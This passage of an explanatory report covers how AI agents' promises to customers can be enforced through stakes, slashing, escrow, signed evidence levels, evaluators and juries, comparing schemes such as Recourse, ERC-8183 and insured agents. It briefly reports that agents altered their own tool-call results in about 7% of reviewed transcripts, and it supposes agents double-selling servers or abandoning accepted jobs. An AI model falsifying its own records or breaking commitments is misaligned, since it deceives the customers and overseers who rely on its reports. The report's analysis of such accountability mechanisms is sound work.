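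If the promises are private, the ledger doesn't show when they expire, but buyers can enforce the rule themselves. The operator locks the deposit until a fixed date, and buyers reject any record that expires less than 30 days before that date. For a booking on 4 March, the deposit must stay locked until at least 3 April. Backdating the record wouldn't help the agent, because buyers check when it expires, not when it was signed.

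Ethereum validators must wait a minimum of about 27 hours before withdrawing their stake. That is usually long enough to catch double-signing, because votes are public and watchers find most conflicts within minutes. If an AI agent sells the same server to two buyers, the buyers may need days to find each other and compare records.

A longer lock reduces the stake required because it gives buyers more time to detect a contradiction. Suppose buyers discover a contradiction at an average rate of 10% per day once the booking has expired. The chance that they have found it is about 50% after a week and 95% after 30 days. For a $10,000 gain that the operator keeps, the stake must be about $19,900 with a one-week lock but only $10,500 with a 30-day lock.

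The cheaper choice depends on how far ahead the agent sells. At 5% interest, the smaller stake, locked for 30 days after delivery, costs $43 for a same-day booking, and the larger stake, locked for a week, costs $19. For a booking made 30 days ahead, the stake is also locked during the month before delivery, which raises the cost to $86 for the smaller stake and $101 for the larger one. An agent that sells far in advance should therefore post a smaller stake and leave it locked for longer after delivery.

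## Promises that are broken rather than contradicted

An agent that never contradicts itself can still break its promises. If the GPU rental agent books gpu-17 for the genetics lab at 14:00 and then leaves the server switched off, the lab's signed record is the same as if the agent had delivered. Penalizing the agent for not delivering therefore requires evidence of what happened at 14:00.

Neither party's word is enough to prove whether the agent delivered. A lab that used the server could deny it to get its money back, and an agent that delivered nothing could say the lab never logged in. A receipt signed by the lab would prove delivery, but a missing one wouldn't prove that the agent failed to deliver, since a dishonest lab could use the server and refuse to sign. The lab's own internet connection might also be at fault. The evidence therefore has to come from a source that neither side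 controls, such as the ledger itself, a third party that signs records, or people who hear both sides.

### Promises about the ledger

Software can check a promise without help if the promise concerns only what appears on a blockchain. Preconfirmations are the clearest example. Ethereum picks its block proposers several minutes ahead, so a proposer can sell a user a signed promise to include a particular payment in its block. The user gets an assurance almost at once instead of waiting for the block. Ethereum's slashing rules don't cover such promises, so the proposer locks up stake in a separate program on the blockchain.

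If the block appears without the payment, the user can prove the fault as follows:

1. The user sends the program the signed promise, which names the payment and the slot.
2. The program checks the signature and looks up the block for that slot. The block's header contains a single hash computed from all the payments in the block.
3. The proposer has a fixed time to show that the payment is there. A short series of hashes linking the payment to the one in the header is enough.
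4. If the proposer can't produce the series, the program takes the stake.

The third step puts the burden of proof on the proposer because proving that a payment is in a block takes much less work than proving that it is missing. Ethereum arranges the payments in a block by position, so proving that one is missing would require checking the whole list.

The program also has to allow for a user who makes the promise impossible to keep. If the user spends the money elsewhere first, the payment becomes invalid and no proposer could include it. The program can detect this by checking the state of the user's account just before the block.

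A missed slot is harder to judge, because a proposer that produces no block may have broken its promise deliberately or its machine may have failed. A designer could set a smaller penalty for missed slots to spare unlucky proposers, but a proposer that wanted to break a promise that was expensive to keep could then skip its turn, giving up the income from the block and paying the smaller penalty.

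This method works because the ledger is complete. Everyone agrees on exactly what the block contains, so software can establish that a payment is missing. A log of server use isn't guaranteed to be complete. An agent could use the same method for a promise to repay a loan by Friday or to place a trade before noon. The haulier's agent could use it for a promise to refund $500 by 6 March, but not for the promise to send the truck.

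### Signed receipts

For events outside the ledger, the next best evidence is a record signed by someone with no stake in the outcome. Recourse, the deposit scheme by Bindschaedler and colleagues, specifies which records are good enough for automatic payment. It covers damage an agent does while carrying out a permitted action rather than failure to deliver, but both kinds of claim need the same kinds of evidence.

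In the paper's main example, an agent may delete rows from one named part of a customer's database. If it deletes too much, software restores the data from a saved copy, and the operator's bond pays for whatever remains lost. The payment depends on the number of rows and the minutes of downtime, up to $1,000, and the bond is $10,000. Before the agent acts, Recourse admits the action only if it passes six tests:

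1. The action can affect only the named part of the database.
2. A recovery procedure is ready, with a recent enough copy of the data.
3. The contract names the records that will count as evidence and who must sign them.
4. The contract covers only losses that someone can measure.
5. The payment formula gives an answer for every valid outcome of the recovery.
6. The bond covers the most that the operator could owe, including on claims already open.

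These tests exclude some of the worst harms an agent can cause. Leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations have no recovery procedure and can't be measured reliably, so Recourse relies on human approval before the agent acts.

Recourse then sorts evidence into four levels. The examples in the table apply them to the rental agent.

| Level | Who vouches for the record | Example | What happens to the claim |
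|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone can check it against public data | A refund recorded on a blockchain | Automatic payment unless someone objects |
| 1 | The infrastructure provider signs it | An independent data centre's log of gpu-17 | Automatic payment unless someone objects |
| 2 | The operator's own software signs it | The rental agent's log of the session | Arbitration |
| 3 | The customer describes what happened | The lab's complaint | The default rule in the contract |

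If the rental company owns the data centre, the log of gpu-17 drops to level 2, because the party facing the claim signed it. Even an honest operator's logs may be unreliable. An investigation by the evaluation group METR, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

After a failure, the software attempts the recovery, then calculates the payment from the remaining loss. On the automatic route, the claimant posts a bond with the claim, and the ledger pays unless someone posts a second bond and disputes the claim within a set period. If the recovery records are missing, the claim goes to arbitration. Claimants receive nothing for losses outside the contract.

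The automatic route depends on someone checking the claims. A watcher who disputes a false claim wins the claimant's bond, and one who disputes a true claim loses their own. If both bonds are $1,000 and checking costs $50, disputing is profitable on average only when the watcher is more than 52.5% sure that the claim is false. If the bonds are $20, disputing always loses money, because the most a watcher can win is less than the cost of checking. Claims over a single GPU hour would have bonds of about this size, so only the two parties would have a reason to check them.

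### What the Recourse tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated database work with deliberate faults. Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that checks permissions and restores what it can but pays no compensation.

In one set of runs, the bond accounted for less than half of Recourse's reduction in uncompensated harm. The comparison system left 5,000 units of uncompensated harm, and Recourse left 2,470. Of the 2,530-unit difference, 1,332 units came from harmful actions that Recourse refused to run because they were poorly specified, and 1,198 came from payments to the people harmed.

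The blockchain contributed nothing to the reduction, since an ordinary escrow run by one company, with the same admission and payment rules, also left 2,470 units. The blockchain matters only if the company might refuse to pay, block a dispute, or disappear with its records. Customers who already trust the marketplace where they hire an agent would do just as well with its escrow.

The scheme was much more sensitive to missing watchers. When nobody challenged inflated claims, losses rose from 3,782 units to 18,853. The tests also contained no independent evidence, because Bindschaedler and colleagues ran the databases and other services on their own machines. All the receipts from those services were therefore level 2, which would send every claim to arbitration. The researchers say getting signatures from real cloud companies remains open engineering work.

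Automatic settlement can also be expensive. Under the paper's price assumptions, an undisputed claim would cost about $167 in fees on Ethereum itself. At the lower fee rate measured on the test network, it would cost about six cents. A low-fee network is therefore essential for small promises.

### Judges

For many promises to customers, no signed receipt could show whether the agent kept them. If an agent promises a market report by Friday and delivers a bad one, somebody has to read it to judge it. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, gives this task to a single evaluator. The client puts the fee for a job into escrow, the agent submits its work, and the evaluator either marks the job complete, which releases the fee, or rejects it. If the job expires first, the client gets the money back.

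This procedure does not take a stake from the agent. CryptoSlate describes the standard, "Agentic Commerce", as narrower than its name implies. A GPU agent that failed to deliver would lose its fee, while the lab might lose a day's work. The agent could also accept more jobs than it could do, complete the best-paid ones and let the rest expire, losing only the fees for the expired jobs.

Some developers who discussed the draft in the *ERC-8183* forum thread worried about the evaluator's power. One asked why clients can't release the money themselves, since this would be faster and more private when nobody disagrees. Another proposed making evaluators put up stake and assigning them to jobs partly at random, so that a client couldn't choose a friendly one. The developers of one such evaluator service put it on a test network but wrote in the thread that they required no stake for the time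 being.

Taking an evaluator's stake raises the original problem again, because someone has to decide that the evaluator judged wrongly. That decision isn't needed when an evaluator signs both "complete" and "rejected" for the same job, because the two signatures prove that it equivocated. The slashing rule for validators could therefore apply to an agent's evaluators even where it can't apply to the agent's work.

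Token-voting courts replace the single evaluator with a jury. In Kleros, the best known, people lock up tokens for a chance to serve as jurors, and locking up more tokens raises their odds of being picked. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and those in the minority lose some of their tokens. This rewards jurors for predicting each other's votes, which should lead them to the truth when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is unclear, they may settle on whatever answer seems most obvious. The losing party pays the arbitration fee, which discourages frivolous disputes but makes small claims risky for honest customers.

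EigenLayer, which lets people pledge staked ETH a second time, enabled slashing on Ethereum's main network in April 2025. Each service that uses EigenLayer writes its own penalty rules and can take only the stake that a participant has allocated to that service. A service could slash for a missed delivery, but it would need its own way to establish that the delivery never came.

EigenLayer's developers designed a separate token, EIGEN, to penalize faults that code can't prove but any reasonable observer would recognize, such as a price service reporting that one bitcoin is worth a dollar. If most of the token's stakers support such a lie, a challenger can create a new version of the token that leaves out their holdings. Users and exchanges then decide which version to accept. This might deter a large and obvious fraud, but not a small broken promise, such as a server being unavailable for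 an hour when an agent had promised access.

A broken promise usually has an identifiable victim, so it matters who receives the slashed money. *STAKESURE* proposed paying it to the users an attack had harmed, instead of destroying it. Users would buy insurance in advance at an auction, and the amount they bought would show how much they stood to lose. EigenLayer has since given services the option to redirect slashed funds. Compensating customers makes them more willing to report a failure, but it also gives them a reason to make false reports.

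### Schemes for agents at the end of 2026

The parts of this machinery in general use mostly don't slash agents. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* provides three registries. The first gives an agent an identity, the second collects ratings from its customers, and the third stores the results of independent checks on its work as scores from 0 to 100. According to RNWY, a company that sells trust scores for agents, the standard has been live on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026.

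The registries can make a broken promise visible, but they attach no penalty to it. One participant in the Ethereum forum discussion of the standard argued that a separate register of incidents was unnecessary because failures would already show up as bad ratings or failed checks, but ratings can be incomplete or misleading. In one version of the standard, a customer could leave a rating only with a permission signed by the agent, so an agent could withhold permission from anyone it planned to cheat. The owner of an identity can also sell it, along with its good record.

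*ERC-8183* is also in use, although it was still a draft when developers deployed it. Noda (2026) reports in *ERC-8183 Explained* that it was running on Arbitrum, BNB Chain and the XRP Ledger within six weeks of its publication in February. The source is a company blog and doesn't show how many jobs these deployments handled.

Insurance schemes are less advanced. The Agentic Risk Standard, the underwriting proposal described in the previous section, is available as open-source software. Fortune (2026) lists researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University and Google DeepMind among its developers. The evidence for it comes from a simulation of 5,000 episodes. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*, underwriting cut users' losses by 24% to 61%, and requiring collateral stopped 15% to 20% of risky transactions.

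Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, put the insurer's money at stake instead of the agent's. An insurer locks up a stake on the agent's behalf, charges a premium and gets access to the agent's private logs. A customer who suffers a loss files a claim. If the insurer refuses to pay, the customer can escalate, and both sides post a bond. A verifier then decides the case. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. If the customer wins, the ledger pays the customer's loss out of the insurer's stake.

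Hu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium under three conditions. Escalating a valid claim must be worth the verifier's fee, the insurer's stake must cover the loss, and the agent must have more to lose than to gain:

agent's own deposit + value of its future business > gain from cheating

The insurer's stake doesn't appear in this last condition, so the stake, like other insurance, compensates customers without deterring the agent. An agent with a $2,000 deposit that could steal $10,000 would be deterred only if its future business were worth more than $8,000. The condition also assumes that every theft leads to a successful claim.

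The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, and a small error rate would change the result. Suppose the insured loss is $10,000, each bond is $500, and the fee is $200. A customer with a false claim risks $700 to win $10,500, so lying pays if the verifier wrongly upholds more than about 6% of false claims. Bonds of $5,000 would raise that threshold to about 26%, but many honest customers couldn't afford them. Hu and Chen call the scheme a design pattern and haven't built it.

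*AgentCity* relies on human judges throughout. Software monitors agents for unusual behavior and can freeze them, but a panel of at least five people decides whether to take an agent's stake, and the loss falls on the agent's human owner. The panel can punish a much wider range of misconduct than a fixed rule could, including poor work and coordinated voting. Panel members must also put up stake, which is meant to prevent bribery. *AgentCity* calculates that corrupting enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of the value of the project under dispute, and concludes that bribery would be irrational. But this holds only if the briber would gain less than that, and someone able to take the project's whole value would still make a profit.

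The paper describes a planned experiment with up to 1,000 agents, but the language model was still undecided and the paper reports no results. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, by one of the same researchers, proposes sending disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organization whose members vote through a blockchain. It, too, presents only a design, illustrated with a worked example.

| Scheme | Status | Fault that costs stake | Who decides |
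|---|---|---|---|
| *ERC-8004* | In use | None | Customers and checkers give scores |
| *ERC-8183* | Draft, with reported deployments | None; the agent loses only its fee | One evaluator per job |
| EigenLayer | In use, for services in general | Whatever each service defines | The service's own rules |
| Insurance reserve of Hua and colleagues | Prototype, tried on a live network | Breaking a registered rule | A trusted verifier |
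| Recourse, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Prototype on a test network | Measurable damage left after recovery | A formula, or arbitrators |
| Insured agents, by Hu and Chen | Design only | Proved misbehavior, paid from the insurer's stake | A verifier, if the insurer refuses |
| *AgentCity* | Design only | Misconduct found by a panel | At least five people |

### The case for discretion

Even perfect evidence wouldn't settle which failures deserve a penalty. Alston and colleagues, whose survey of network penalties is discussed above, point out that people will use AI agents for decisions under uncertainty, where rules written in advance can't cover every case. When such a decision turns out badly, it is often hard to tell whether the agent broke a rule or used its judgment properly and was unlucky.

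Companies have the same problem with employees, and they handle it with bonuses, promotion and the threat of dismissal, rarely with fines. A manager who has seen the work decides who gets them. If an employer could specify good performance in advance, it could write the requirements into the contract. A blockchain has no manager by design, so its designers have to spell out the penalties beforehand. This suits validators, whose duties are narrow and repetitive.

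Alston and colleagues give the example of an investment agent that finds a very profitable bet against a stock. The bet might damage the wider market, where the client has other holdings, or expose the client to a lawsuit. A rule that penalized losses would punish sensible risks that failed and miss a profitable trade that the client would have forbidden. They want automated penalties for agents to leave room for judgment.

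One reply is that a penalty can enforce limits on an agent without judging the choices it makes within them. Hua and colleagues distinguish objective rules, such as never sending money to a particular account, from subjective ones, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes, and their scheme covers only the objective ones. A company can promise that its agent will stay below a spending cap, pay only approved merchants, or ask before deleting anything. The investment agent could still choose its trades while a bond backed a promise never to bet against a stock.

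To enforce such promises, software records each action the agent takes through its tools and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a small bond. The company then has three days to hand the full record to the verifier, and it loses if it misses the deadline or if the record doesn't match the fingerprints. As with preconfirmations, the party that can produce the evidence has to produce it. Hua and colleagues ran 16 test claims on Base, a low-cost network connected to Ethereum, where the recording cost less than a cent per session.

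They also applied the method to three standard sets of agent tests. It caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after they changed some of the agents' software to record things like user consent in fixed fields. These figures overstate the method's performance, because most of the violations came from a test set whose attacks were known in advance. For that set, the rules could include the exact phishing link an attacker would try to make the agent send. On the other two sets, the method caught 18% of runs with violations before the software change and 59% after.

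The method also raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a violation. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The agent did so, but the address wasn't on the approved list, so the software counted the email as a violation. Under slashing, a company would have paid a penalty even though its agent did what the customer asked.

Another weakness in the evidence is that the scheme assumes the company has installed the recording software correctly, and the company runs that software on its own machines. By the standards of Recourse, these records are only level 2 and should go to arbitration. The fingerprints don't reveal actions that the software failed to record.

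Narrow promises work best when both sides can agree on exceptions as they arise. Suppose gpu-17 overheats at 13:55 and the rental agent moves the lab to an identical server. The move is sensible, but it breaks the recorded promise to provide gpu-17. A fixed penalty for breaking that promise would encourage the agent to leave the lab on a failing machine. If the lab signs its consent to the change, as it would for an altered booking, the agent can move it without risking its stake. This works only if someone at the lab, or the lab's own agent, answers within five minutes.
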